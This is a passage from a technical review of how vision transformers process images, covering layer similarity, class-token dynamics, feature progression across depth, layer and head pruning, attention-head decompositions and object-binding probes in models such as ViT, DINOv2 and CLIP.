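Raghu and colleagues computed CKA for every pair of layers in several networks, including intermediate steps such as the normalised tokens and the hidden activations of the MLP blocks. The ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages, with little similarity between low and high layers. Similarity was much more even across the layers of the vision transformers, whose lowest and highest layers resembled each other far more than those of the ResNets.

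Raghu and colleagues found that the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the transformer's layers resembled none of the ResNet's. The researchers think this is because those layers mainly work on the class token.

The evenness comes partly from the architecture. The plus sign in each update formula is a skip connection, which carries the old vector past the block. If the blocks add little compared with the old vectors, neighbouring layers will look alike whatever the blocks compute. To test this, Raghu and colleagues trained several vision transformers, each without skip connections in one layer. The layers before that layer then had very little similarity to the layers after it, so the evenness depends on the carried-over vectors. Performance dropped by 4% when the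 skip connections were missing from a layer in the middle of the network.

The 4% drop is small, but each network was trained without the connection and could adapt to its absence. Removing the same connection from an already trained network could cause a much larger drop, so the 4% doesn't show how much an ordinary vision transformer relies on it.

Similarity between layers is more even in a vision transformer than in a ResNet, but it still varies. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared each token directly with the same token at other depths, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In a range of vision transformers, consecutive layers formed a few groups, with high similarity within each group and lower similarity between groups.

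### When the class token starts to change

If a block adds $f(z)$ to a token $z$, the ratio $\lVert z\rVert/\lVert f(z)\rVert$ gives the length of the carried-over vector relative to the computed one. The block can change the token's direction by at most 6 degrees at a ratio of 10, and by at most 30 degrees at a ratio of 2.

Raghu and colleagues measured this ratio in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. In the first half of the network, it was high for the class token and lower for the patch tokens, so the class token passed through mostly unchanged while the blocks reworked the patch tokens. In the second half, the blocks changed the class token more, and the patch tokens passed through mostly unchanged. The ratios were higher than in a ResNet-50 throughout the network.

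The ratio shows when the class token changes, but the reversal isn't necessarily the point where the token begins collecting information from the patches. The ratio measures only length, and an MLP block could add the same long vector for every image. Other measurements are needed to show whether the class token changes differently for different images.

Jacobs and colleagues later confirmed the timing for the class token in DINOv2. The token changed direction sharply in the late layers and settled only in the last group of layers, after the patches and registers had settled. A small disturbance to the class token also altered its final direction more when they introduced the disturbance late.

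In some models, patch tokens still change a lot in the second half of the layers. Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, averaged patch tokens over 50,000 ImageNet images. In the late layers of the self-supervised models they studied, the vector added to the token was longer than the one it already held. DINOv3's patch tokens grew 63 times longer from the first layer to the last.

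### Collecting in the last layer

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tested how early the class token is needed. They ran a trained ViT-B/16 without it for the first 11 layers, so that the patches could attend only to each other. For the last layer, they inserted a class token that had gone through the network without any patches and was therefore identical for every image. With no retraining, ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.20% to 78.61%, and they concluded that the class token gathers global information mostly in the last layer.

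The experiment shows that a single layer can collect most of what the prediction needs, but linear probes suggest that the class token normally collects much of this information before the last layer. In *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), a classifier trained on the class token of a ViT-B/16 was right for 81.3% of test images after layer 11, compared with 84.2% after layer 12, the last layer. If the token collected information mainly in the last layer, accuracy would have been poor before it.

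Both results would make sense if the patch tokens keep their information after the class token has copied it. The class token could then get from the patch tokens in the last layer what it would have gotten in earlier layers. The 5.6-point drop that Ghiasi and colleagues found could also have more than one cause, because removing the class token from the early layers prevents the patch tokens from getting information from it.

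In the usual design, the same weights have to both direct the exchange of information between patches and summarise the patches for the classifier. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, suspected that these two tasks conflict, and they trained versions of the 12-layer DeiT-Small in which the class token enters at a later layer.

| Where the class token enters | ImageNet accuracy |
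|---|---|
| At the start, as usual | 79.9% |
| After 2, 4 or 8 layers | 80.0% |
| After 10 layers | 80.5% |
| After 11 layers | 80.3% |
| Nowhere (average pooling) | 80.3% |
| After 12 layers, with 2 extra class-attention layers | 80.8% |

The class-attention layers in the last row are the core of CaiT. In these layers only the class token produces queries and gets updated, so the patch tokens receive no information from it. These layers need less computation than ordinary ones because the number of attention weights grows with the number of patches, not its square. A network with 10 ordinary layers and 2 class-attention layers reached 80.3% accuracy with 13% less computation than DeiT-Small.

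These results are good evidence that a network can do without an early class token. They are only weak evidence that an early one does harm, because the differences are half a point and the runs were not repeated. The drop in accuracy that Ghiasi and colleagues saw disappears when the network is trained with a late class token, at least in this smaller model. Much of that drop probably came from disturbing weights that had adapted to an early class token.

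### Three phases of token similarity

Krishna Kumar also measured how similar an image's patch tokens are to each other at every layer of ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. The "raw" similarity is the average cosine between two patch tokens. The "centred" version first subtracts the image's average patch token, so that a component common to all patches doesn't count. Krishna Kumar describes three phases in all three models: a steep fall at the start, a long plateau of low similarity, and a rise in the last few layers.

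Position embeddings cause much of the initial fall. Adding them lowered the raw similarity in ViT-B from 0.54 to 0.21. When Krishna Kumar scaled them down to zero in the trained networks, accuracy dropped to near chance. But accuracy was only about three points lower when Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their network without position embeddings from the start.

The evidence for the climb is weaker. Raw similarity climbs in all three models, and in ViT-B it rises from 0.25 after layer 9 to 0.69 after layer 12. Centred similarity, which Krishna Kumar prefers, climbs only in ViT-L, from about 0 to 0.11. In ViT-S it peaks at 0.08 after layer 7 and then falls, and in ViT-B it never exceeds 0.014 after the first layer. By Krishna Kumar's own count, the plateau in ViT-B lasts for all 12 layers, so that model has no climb.

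Centring is a poor way to look for agreement among patches because the centred vectors must add up to zero. If they all have the same length, the average cosine between two of the 196 is exactly $-1/195 \approx -0.005$, however similar the tokens were beforehand. Krishna Kumar reports this value for ViT-B just after the position embeddings. The average cosine is higher when the lengths are uneven, for example when many patches lie slightly to one side of the average and a few lie far out on the other. The raw measure detects patches becoming alike, but it cannot separate a shared class signal from a shared vector that is the same for every image.

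### What class-token centrality measures

In the study, the "centrality" of ViT-B's class token fell from 0.502 in the first layer to 0.004 in the last. Krishna Kumar interprets this as the network bypassing the class token and relying instead on a consensus among the patches, and links more complete bypassing to better models.

To compute centrality, one averages a layer's attention weights over its heads, which gives a table $P$ of 197 × 197 shares. Imagine stepping from token to token at random, choosing each next token in proportion to the attention the current one gives it. The centrality of the class token is the fraction of steps that land on it in the long run:

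$$\pi_{\text{cls}} = \sum_i \pi_i P_{i,\text{cls}}$$

Every weight in this sum is the attention from some token *to* the class token. The class token collects information through the weights in its own row, $P_{\text{cls},j}$, which affect its centrality only indirectly.

The class token's centrality can differ widely from the share of its input that it collects from the patches. If every patch gives the class token a share $a$ of its attention, and the class token gives itself a share $s$, then its centrality is $\pi_{\text{cls}} = a/(1 - s + a)$. With $a = 0.01$ and $s = 0.99$, the centrality is 0.5, about the value in ViT-B's first layer, although the class token takes only 1% of its input from the patches. With $a = 0$ and $s = 0$, the class token takes all its input from the patches, but its centrality is 0. The patches in CaiT also give the class token no attention, yet the model makes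 its whole prediction from the class token.

Probe results from the same study, shown here with layers numbered from 1, confirm that centrality does not correspond to the information in the class token.

| Layer of ViT-B | Class-token centrality | Probe accuracy on the class token | Raw patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 2.3% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.310 | 18.8% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.305 | 26.4% | 0.25 |
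| 7 | 0.099 | 38.3% | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.007 | 60.4% | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.004 | 81.3% | 0.46 |
| 12 | 0.004 | 84.2% | 0.69 |

If all 197 tokens shared attention evenly, each token's centrality would be 0.005. The class token is close to this value by layer 9, so it receives about as much attention as an average patch. Over the same layers, it becomes a nearly complete summary of the image. A standard vision transformer makes its prediction from the class token alone.

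However, late in the network, the patches hardly use the class token to exchange information with each other. This fits Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that the network still works when the patches go through 11 layers without it.

The link to better models is also doubtful. "Better" here means that the classes are arranged more symmetrically in the final layer, as they are in ViT-B. But ViT-L has both a higher final centrality (0.010) and a higher probe accuracy (85.5%) than ViT-B. Krishna Kumar analysed trained networks without intervening in them and calls the claims correlational.

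### Which features appear at which depth

As the class token gains information, the patch tokens appear to lose their original content. Krishna Kumar trained linear decoders to recover each patch's initial vector from its later token. In ViT-B the recovery score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.79 after layer 1 to 0.05 after layer 12. Letting the decoder use all the patches at once raised the score by less than 0.03 at any layer, so the missing content had not moved to other patches in a form that a linear decoder could recover.

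The final tokens still contain most of the information about the image, in another form. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained a second transformer to reconstruct images from the final tokens of a ViT-B/16. The reconstructed images kept the layout, shapes and colours of the originals. When they fed these images to the ViT, it classified 60% correctly, compared with 84% for images reconstructed from the initial patch vectors.

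Rathjens and colleagues recoloured objects before feeding the images in, to check that the network rebuilding the images wasn't just filling in typical colours. The false colours survived in the ViT's reconstructions, so the ViT does carry the colour of the particular object to its last layer. In reconstructions from DETR, an object detector, the colours shifted towards typical ones, and a green stop sign came out red. Recolouring also lowered the ViT's accuracy but not DETR's, so colour affects the ViT's output too.

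The layers' contributions change in a regular order. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled the 768 output neurons of every MLP block in four 12-layer models: a supervised ViT, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. For each neuron, an automatic method finds which of about 113,000 images activate it most and picks the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000 common English words.

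In all four models, colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different labels per layer started below 100 and roughly doubled, partly because early neurons duplicate each other. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, for example, 19 neurons had the label "green".

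Differences between training methods appear mainly in the later layers. In CLIP, which learns from captions, about a quarter of the labelled neurons in the late layers responded to activities such as golf or cooking. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle layers responded to textures and materials.

A ResNet-50 showed the same order of categories, although only the ResNet's architecture limits early layers to small neighbourhoods. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex features may need several nonlinear steps. Ghiasi and colleagues had seen a similar progression by a different method, generating images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. The images showed edges and textures in early layers, then parts of objects, and finally whole objects.

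The labels have weaknesses. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons whose label fitted better than the average for their layer, about 320 of 768, so the analysis leaves out more than half of each layer. A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, and sorting the words into categories involved chatbots and some subjective choices. But the broad order is the same in four models and under two methods, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the labelling.

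The disappearance of colour neurons is compatible with the reconstructions, in which colour survives to the end, because the two studies measured different things. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled what each MLP block adds to the residual stream, whereas Rathjens and colleagues reconstructed images from everything the tokens have accumulated there. Late layers seldom add information about colour, but most of what early layers added remains.

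Features also spread out across the image. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) traced the 49 patch tokens of a vision transformer back to the image and found that each token traces back to a local area in early layers and to scattered areas in deep ones. Tokens can still represent their own location for many layers. In layer 5 of a ViT-B/16, Ghiasi and colleagues found a feature that responded to the patches of a gravel road but not to the lizard sitting on it. In the last layer, however, a feature for shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image. Training adjusts that layer only through its effect on the class token, and the same weights apply to every token, so the even spread may be a by-product of gathering information for the class token.

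### Replacing groups of similar layers

The similarity of tokens in neighbouring layers suggests that some layers might be unnecessary but doesn't prove it, because a small change to a token can be essential. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) makes this point and notes that the similarity patterns of vision transformers vary with architecture and training.

Jacobs and colleagues tested whether the layers of a group perform the same function. In DINOv2's Base model, swapping layers within a group preserved accuracy, but bringing in a layer from another group made it collapse. They then trained an imitation of the model that runs a few distinct layers repeatedly, for 12 steps in total, to reproduce the original's tokens at every step. The imitation reached 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet with two distinct layers and 83.0% with three, compared with 84.5% for the original.

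This shows that a network with far fewer weights can follow nearly the same path. It does not show that DINOv2 itself repeats one operation. The repeated layers receive a learned signal that tells them which step they are at, so they can behave differently each time. Jacobs and colleagues also found untrained vision transformers easier to imitate than trained ones, which suggests that the architecture accounts for part of the effect. In small models, randomly leaving out layers during training made the remaining layers more alike.

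Tomar and colleagues argue that there is no need to assume repetition, because small steps in a similar direction would produce the same groups. They replaced each group with a single ordinary layer, starting from one member's weights or the average of the members' weights. They then trained the shortened network to match the original's tokens at the end of each group. The shortened network needs half the computation, whereas the imitation by Jacobs and colleagues still runs all 12 steps.

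| Model | 12 layers | 6 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy | 84.6% | 84.2% | 82.4% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet accuracy | 85.2% | 84.4% | 83.4% |
| DINOv2, segmentation score | 47.3 | 42.9 | |
| DINOv3, segmentation score | 54.9 | 47.4 | |

Removing half the layers barely reduces classification accuracy. It is less clear how much the groups contribute to this result, since a pruning method that ignores them lost only 0.4 to 1.1 points at the same depth. Attention seems to matter more than depth. When Tomar and colleagues kept all 12 layers but replaced some of them with networks that process each token separately, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 2.0 points, more than it did from halving the depth.

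The shortened networks were retrained, so they show that six layers can learn to do the work of twelve. Deleting six layers from the original network without retraining is a different experiment, because all twelve may still be doing part of that work.

Segmentation, which needs a class for every location, loses 4.4 and 7.5 points. The imitation by Jacobs and colleagues, with three distinct layers, also lost more in segmentation (4.5 points) than in classification (1.5 points). The class token can thus reach nearly the same summary in far fewer steps, while the details held in individual patch tokens depend more on the intermediate steps. A layer that looks redundant when measured only by image-level accuracy may still be necessary for processing the patches.

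## What individual attention heads contribute

Each attention head adds its own term to the final class token through the residual stream. Researchers have used these terms to calculate how much each head raises or lowers a class score, and to name the image property each head responds to. Retraining a network with half its layers doesn't reveal what each part of the original does, even though the smaller network can be nearly as accurate.

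### Splitting a logit by head and patch

In ViT-B/16, splitting the terms of all 144 heads by source token gives 28,368 pieces of the form $A_{\text{cls},j}\,v_jW_O$. Turning a piece into a contribution to a class score means following it through the final layer normalisation and the output matrix. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $m$ of the token's 768 numbers, divides by their spread $s$, multiplies by a learned vector $\gamma$ and adds a learned vector $\beta$:

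$$\text{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - m}{s} + \beta$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Let $w_k$ be the column of the output matrix for class $k$. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are both linear, so one can apply them to the column instead of the token, which gives $\tilde{w}_k = \gamma \odot w_k - \text{mean}(\gamma \odot w_k)$. The logit is then

$$\text{logit}_k = \frac{1}{s}\Big[\sum_{\ell,h,j}\big(A_{\text{cls},j}^{\ell,h}\,v_j^{\ell,h}W_O^{\ell,h}\big)\cdot\tilde{w}_k + \sum_\ell \text{MLP}_\ell(\text{cls})\cdot\tilde{w}_k + z_0^{\text{cls}}\cdot\tilde{w}_k\Big] + \beta\cdot w_k$$

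Summing a head's pieces over all tokens $j$ gives the head's contribution, and summing one patch's pieces over all heads and layers gives the patch's contribution.

Gandelsman and colleagues do this for CLIP, using a sentence vector in place of the class column. They divide the subtracted mean and $\beta$ equally among the head pieces, which leaves the total unchanged but slightly affects each piece's share.

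The equation is exact only for the spread $s$ that the network had on that image. Suppose one head adds 4 to the goldfinch score before division by $s$, another adds 2, and $s$ is 2. Their contributions are 2 and 1, so removing the second head should lower the score from 3 to 2. But if removing it also lowers $s$ to 1.6, the first head's contribution rises to 2.5, so the score falls only to 2.5.

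The missing indirect effects matter more, and they involve patches as well as heads. By layer 11, the token at the position of a goldfinch's beak also contains information from other patches, so its contribution doesn't come from the beak's pixels alone.

### The last layers write most of the output

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing some of them with their averages over the ImageNet validation images. They replaced terms only in the final sum, so later layers still received the original outputs. They used three versions of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images.

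Replacing the terms of all MLP blocks at once lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14, and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. Replacing the attention terms of all layers except the last four hardly changed accuracy, but replacing the last four as well reduced it drastically. This is consistent with the class token changing little in the first half of the network.

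The MLP blocks and early layers may still be needed, because replacing only their direct terms leaves their influence on later layers intact. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found that removing the whole output of a single MLP or attention block in a ViT-B lowered performance by about 10%. This is a larger drop than the one from replacing the direct terms of every MLP block in CLIP, though the models differ.

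### Labelling heads with text

CLIP's head contributions are in the same space as its sentence vectors, so they can be described in words. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this, TextSpan, and applied it to the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. TextSpan starts with a head's contributions for many images and a pool of 3,498 descriptions, most of them general phrases that ChatGPT generated.

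TextSpan calculates the dot product of each description with the head's contribution for every image, then picks the description whose dot products vary most across images. It removes that description's direction from the contributions and the remaining descriptions, then repeats the search.

Suppose a head's contributions for four images, after subtracting their average, are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The candidate labels are "a sphere" at (1, 0), "a ball" at (0.8, 0.6) and "a red object" at (0, 1). Their dot products with the contributions have variances of 9, 6.12 and 1, so TextSpan picks "a sphere" first. After it removes that direction, the variance is 0.36 for "a ball" and 1 for "a red object", so "a red object" becomes the second label. This removal keeps near-synonyms from filling the list.

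For some heads, the top descriptions share an obvious theme. The table shows a few of them, with layers numbered from 1 to 24.

| Property | Layer | Examples of top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 23 | "A semicircular arch", "An oval" |
| Colour | 23 | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| Location | 22 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Number | 24 | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 10" |
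| No clear theme | 21 | "Image of a police car", "Picture taken in Laos", "Desert sandstorm" |

Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels by retrieving the images whose head contributions best matched a description, and those images fit the description. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the contributions that pushed a location head towards "Photo taken in Paris, France" came from the tokens covering the tower.

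The labels are still less precise than they seem. The number head's list mixes two different properties, counts of objects and pictures of numerals. The pool of descriptions was also weighted towards colours and letters, because Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more of these after seeing the first results. TextSpan also returns a list for every head, even one that doesn't track any property people have a word for.

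When the researchers kept only the part of each late head's contribution that 60 descriptions could express, and averaged out the other terms, accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%. This is weak evidence that the descriptions capture what the heads contribute, because each head in this model passes on only 64 numbers. Its contribution can therefore vary in only about 64 directions, and 60 descriptions cover nearly all of them. With fewer descriptions, the generated phrases preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions, which is more informative.

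### Removing heads that follow the background

If a head provides information about location, removing it should improve accuracy where location is misleading. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. CLIP often mistakes a land bird on water for a water bird. They identified the location heads by their labels, replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

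| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five tries | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Overall accuracy rose from between 73% and 77% to about 84% in all three models. In ViT-L/14, removing the location heads raised accuracy in the worst group by 25 points, while removing random heads raised it by ten. Removing the location heads clearly worked better, even though the random result was the best of five tries.

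In ViT-L/14, accuracy for water birds on water fell only from 93.1% to 92.1%. It fell more in ViT-B/16 (86.1% to 80.5%) and ViT-H/14 (69.8% to 62.3%), where the background had been helping the model give the right answer. ViT-H/14 still misclassified more than half of the water birds on land, so the background probably also affects its prediction through heads without a location label.

### Models without a text encoder

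Most vision transformers have no text encoder to supply the labels. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends the method to DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT. The paper's program traces the recorded operations backwards from the output, collecting the terms of the sum until it reaches a nonlinear operation. This works even for Swin and MaxViT, whose attention covers windows or grids of patches.

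They then trained a separate linear map $f_i$ for every component to translate its contribution $c_i$ into CLIP's space. For each image, training minimises

$$1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert_F$$

where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's summary of the same image. The first part makes the translated contributions add up to a vector that points in the same direction as CLIP's. The second part keeps each map close to a rotation, so that the property that varies most in a component's contribution still does so after translation.

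The translation can be checked on DeiT, because TextSpan can also label DeiT's components directly, using the model's own class vectors. On average, 18.5% of a component's top ten class names matched exactly, compared with 8% when all components shared a single unconstrained map. The 18.5% match is far better than chance with 1,000 classes, but most of the labels still differed.

The models also differed in which layers produced their output. When Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged out the layers' direct contributions one layer at a time, starting from the last, the accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 soon dropped to zero. The accuracy of the four models trained on ImageNet declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers. They conclude that training on ImageNet spreads the information for its classes redundantly across layers. DINO, which was trained without labels,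 behaved like the supervised models, so supervision doesn't explain the difference. But CLIP and DINOv2 are only two models, and they were also trained on far more images.

Balasubramanian and colleagues score every pairing of component and property, rather than assigning each component a single role. The score measures how closely the component's contribution follows the whole summary along the relevant text directions, such as "beach", "forest" and "city" for location. Many components of the ImageNet models scored well for the same property. In Swin and MaxViT, no single component responded strongly to any property, but groups of components did.

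Averaging out the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds raised worst-group accuracy on a rebuilt version of Waterbirds in all six models. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP, from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO and from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT, while DINOv2, already at 96.7%, gained about one point. An intervention can therefore be useful even when the components it targets have more than one role.

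### What queries and keys compare

Text labels describe a head's output but don't explain why the head collects information from one patch and not another. That depends on the match between queries and keys. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) splits this match into parts that depend on position and parts that depend on content.

They first split every patch token, using averages over 5,000 ImageNet photographs:

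$$x_p = \mu + \pi_p + c_p$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average over all images and positions, $\pi_p$ is the average at position $p$ minus $\mu$, and $c_p$ is the remainder for this image. For example, if one of a token's numbers averages 2 overall and 5 in the top left corner, and is 4 there in a given photograph, its three parts are 2, 3 and −1.

The next step splits the head's matching rule. Before scaling, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_iW_QW_K^\top x_j^\top$. A singular value decomposition breaks the matrix $W_QW_K^\top$ into 64 modes, each consisting of a query direction $u_m$, a key direction $v_m$ and a strength $\sigma_m$:

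$$q_i\cdot k_j = \sum_{m=1}^{64}\sigma_m\,(x_i\cdot u_m)(x_j\cdot v_m)$$

The directions within each set are at right angles to each other, so the modes don't overlap. Replacing each $x$ with its three parts shows what a mode compares. Suppose a mode has strength 2, the query token has a content part of 3 and a position part of 0.5 along $u_m$, and the key token has a content part of 0.2 and a position part of 2 along $v_m$. Leaving the overall average aside, the mode adds 15.4 to the score, of which 1.2 comes from content with content, 2 from position with position, and 12.2 from content with position.

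In DINOv2, content-content modes link parts of an object, such as an ear and a snout. Position-position modes form patterns, such as a gradient from left to right, regardless of what the image shows. Content-position modes respond to an object part depending on where it is in the image.

Doshi and colleagues measured the size of these interactions in a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2's Base model. Content-content interactions were the largest in both, followed by content-position interactions, and the two together dominated most clearly in the deeper layers. Content-position interactions made up a larger share in DINOv2 than in the supervised model in every layer. DINOv2's interactions were also spread over many modes, while a few strong modes dominated the supervised model's heads.

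The position parts of the tokens also collapsed from a two-dimensional grid to nearly a line by layer 5 in the supervised network, whereas in DINOv2 neighbouring positions stayed neighbours through all 12 layers. Doshi and colleagues attribute this difference to self-supervised training, but the two models also differ in training images, patch size and the use of registers.

"Position" here includes more than the position embedding. Photographs often have sky at the top, so the average token at the top partly represents sky, and the method counts this as position. The researchers' check that the content part contains no position information was also bound to succeed. Subtracting the average at each place leaves all places with the same average, so a linear probe trained on the same tokens can do no better than guess.

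Some interactions don't affect attention. The interaction between a query's content and the overall average $\mu$ in the keys adds the same amount to every patch's score, so the softmax cancels it. The decomposition also leaves out $W_V$ and $W_O$, so it can't show what information the head passes on.

### Does each head have a single job?

Doshi and colleagues sorted the modes by how much they involve position, content and the overall average, and found that most fell clearly into one group. Heads showed the same tendency when the researchers added up their modes, so they conclude that studying single heads can be meaningful. They qualify this in their appendix, where they report that the finer specialisation appeared in individual modes and that modes within one head often did different things. A "content" head could also compare shapes, animals or anything else that varies between images.

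TextSpan's lists are mixed too. Having a single job could mean that a head follows only one property, or that no other head follows that property. The police car, Laos and sandstorm head doesn't meet the first definition, and the colour head doesn't meet the second, since at least four of the 64 late heads have only colour descriptions among their top five. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that some heads may have a coherent role only in combination with others. *DeAR* (2026) introduces a score for how concentrated a head's descriptions are, which separates heads that focus on one attribute from mixed ones. In language models, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches the label it was given on a narrow task.

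Melander and colleagues tested specialisation without labels. For each image, they estimated how much each head in a layer of ViT-B contributed to the top class, including its effects through later layers. They measured how unevenly the heads contributed on a scale from 0 (all 12 heads contribute equally) to 1 (one head contributes everything). The real heads scored only slightly higher than random groupings of the same dimensions, and the difference was well within the variation between images. They call the heads "minimally specialized".

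This contradicts the idea that a few heads produce each prediction, but it's compatible with heads having different functions. If one head responds to shape, another to colour and a third to location, all three may contribute to the prediction for every photograph, and the score will then be low even though the heads are fully specialised.

Removing heads tests how replaceable they are. In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) cut most of the 144 heads from DINOv2's Base model. They left the remaining heads unchanged and retrained the rest of the network to imitate the original. They used training to select which heads to keep, and compared this selection with a random one.

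| Heads kept | ImageNet accuracy, chosen by training | ImageNet accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.4% | 62.5% |
| 12 | 75.5% | 68.3% |
| 24 | 80.6% | 72.7% |
| 48 | 82.1% | 77.4% |

The choice of heads clearly matters, but there seem to be many good choices. When 24 heads were chosen, separate runs reached similar accuracy but had only 2 heads in common. When the researchers trained on class labels instead, the runs had 20 in common.

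Książek and colleagues also sorted heads by their attention maps. Some heads attend smoothly to the local area, some to objects or their parts, and some, called "router" heads, to a few isolated patches. All three types were among the heads that most often survived pruning. Several heads had near-duplicates in the same layer, judging by their attention maps.

A head's importance also depends on which other heads remain. In one network with 12 heads left, removing a single head lowered accuracy by 53.6%, and removing another lowered it by 31.3%. These figures don't measure how much the original DINOv2 relies on either head, because the reduced network had almost no spare heads. Likewise, the repetition-sensitive head in Murphy's networks became the only active head under a severe penalty on information.

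In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) measured importance in a way that allows for such dependence. They studied four video transformers with 384 heads each. In each of 3,000 trials they removed a random quarter of the heads, then scored each head by the average loss of accuracy in the trials that removed it. In V-JEPA, removing the highest-scoring quarter lowered accuracy at recognising actions by 34.3 points, while removing the lowest-scoring quarter raised it by 3.9 points. Many of the same heads also mattered for recognising objects and the direction of movement.

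Even these scores missed the joint effects of heads. Removing a set of V-JEPA heads that attend over short distances did more damage than removing the same number of the highest-scoring heads. Each short-range head attends only to nearby patches, but together these heads connect distant parts of the video by passing information from layer to layer.

A head's score also depends on the MLP blocks. When Yang and colleagues switched off the MLP block that follows a layer's heads, the ranking of some of those heads changed substantially. They also kept only the lower-scoring half of V-JEPA's heads and retrained just the MLP blocks, which restored part of the lost accuracy. Some heads therefore score low partly because the MLP blocks make little use of their output.

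## How patches are grouped into objects and objects are compared

Most measurements of attention heads concern a single label for the whole image. When an image contains several objects, a network may also represent which patches belong to the same object, which researchers call object binding. For example, in a picture of two identical red cars next to a red boat, patches from the two cars can look alike and share a class but belong to different objects, while patches from a car and the boat can share a color but differ in both class and object.

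| Pair of patches | Look alike | Same class | Same object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors of the left and right cars | Yes | Yes | No |
| Door and wheel of the left car | No | Yes | Yes |
| Door of the left car and hull of the boat | Yes | No | No |

A network that grouped patches by appearance would get all three pairs wrong, while one that grouped them by class would get only the two doors wrong. Pairs like the two doors are uncommon in ordinary photographs, so a network without any binding could still score well on pairs from those photographs.

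Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, show that only position can distinguish patches with identical pixels. Without position embeddings, two such patches have the same query, key and value, so attention gives them the same update and they stay identical in every layer. Evidence that binding depends on position is therefore not evidence against binding. The question is whether position alone, or similarity alone, explains the results.

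### A probe for pairs of patches

Li and colleagues trained a probe on frozen networks. It takes the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix, $b$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two vectors lets the probe detect relationships that a linear probe would miss. Suppose one dimension is +1 on the left car and −1 on the right car. The product is +1 for two patches of the same car and −1 for patches of different cars. A linear probe can only add a score for each patch, which gives 2 or −2 for the same car and 0 for different cars, and no single threshold separates these. Attention heads compare queries and keys through the same kind of product, so later layers could use the information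 too.

The training data came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. Always answering "different" is right for 72.6% of the pairs, and using a threshold on the distance between the two vectors is right for 77.2%.

| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
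| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 0.13 |

Li and colleagues conclude that binding depends on the training objective, since MAE has a similar architecture but stays close to the baseline. However, the comparison favours DINOv2 over CLIP. To line up the patch grids, they gave DINOv2 each photograph whole but cut it into separate crops for CLIP, so patches in different crops could not exchange information in CLIP.

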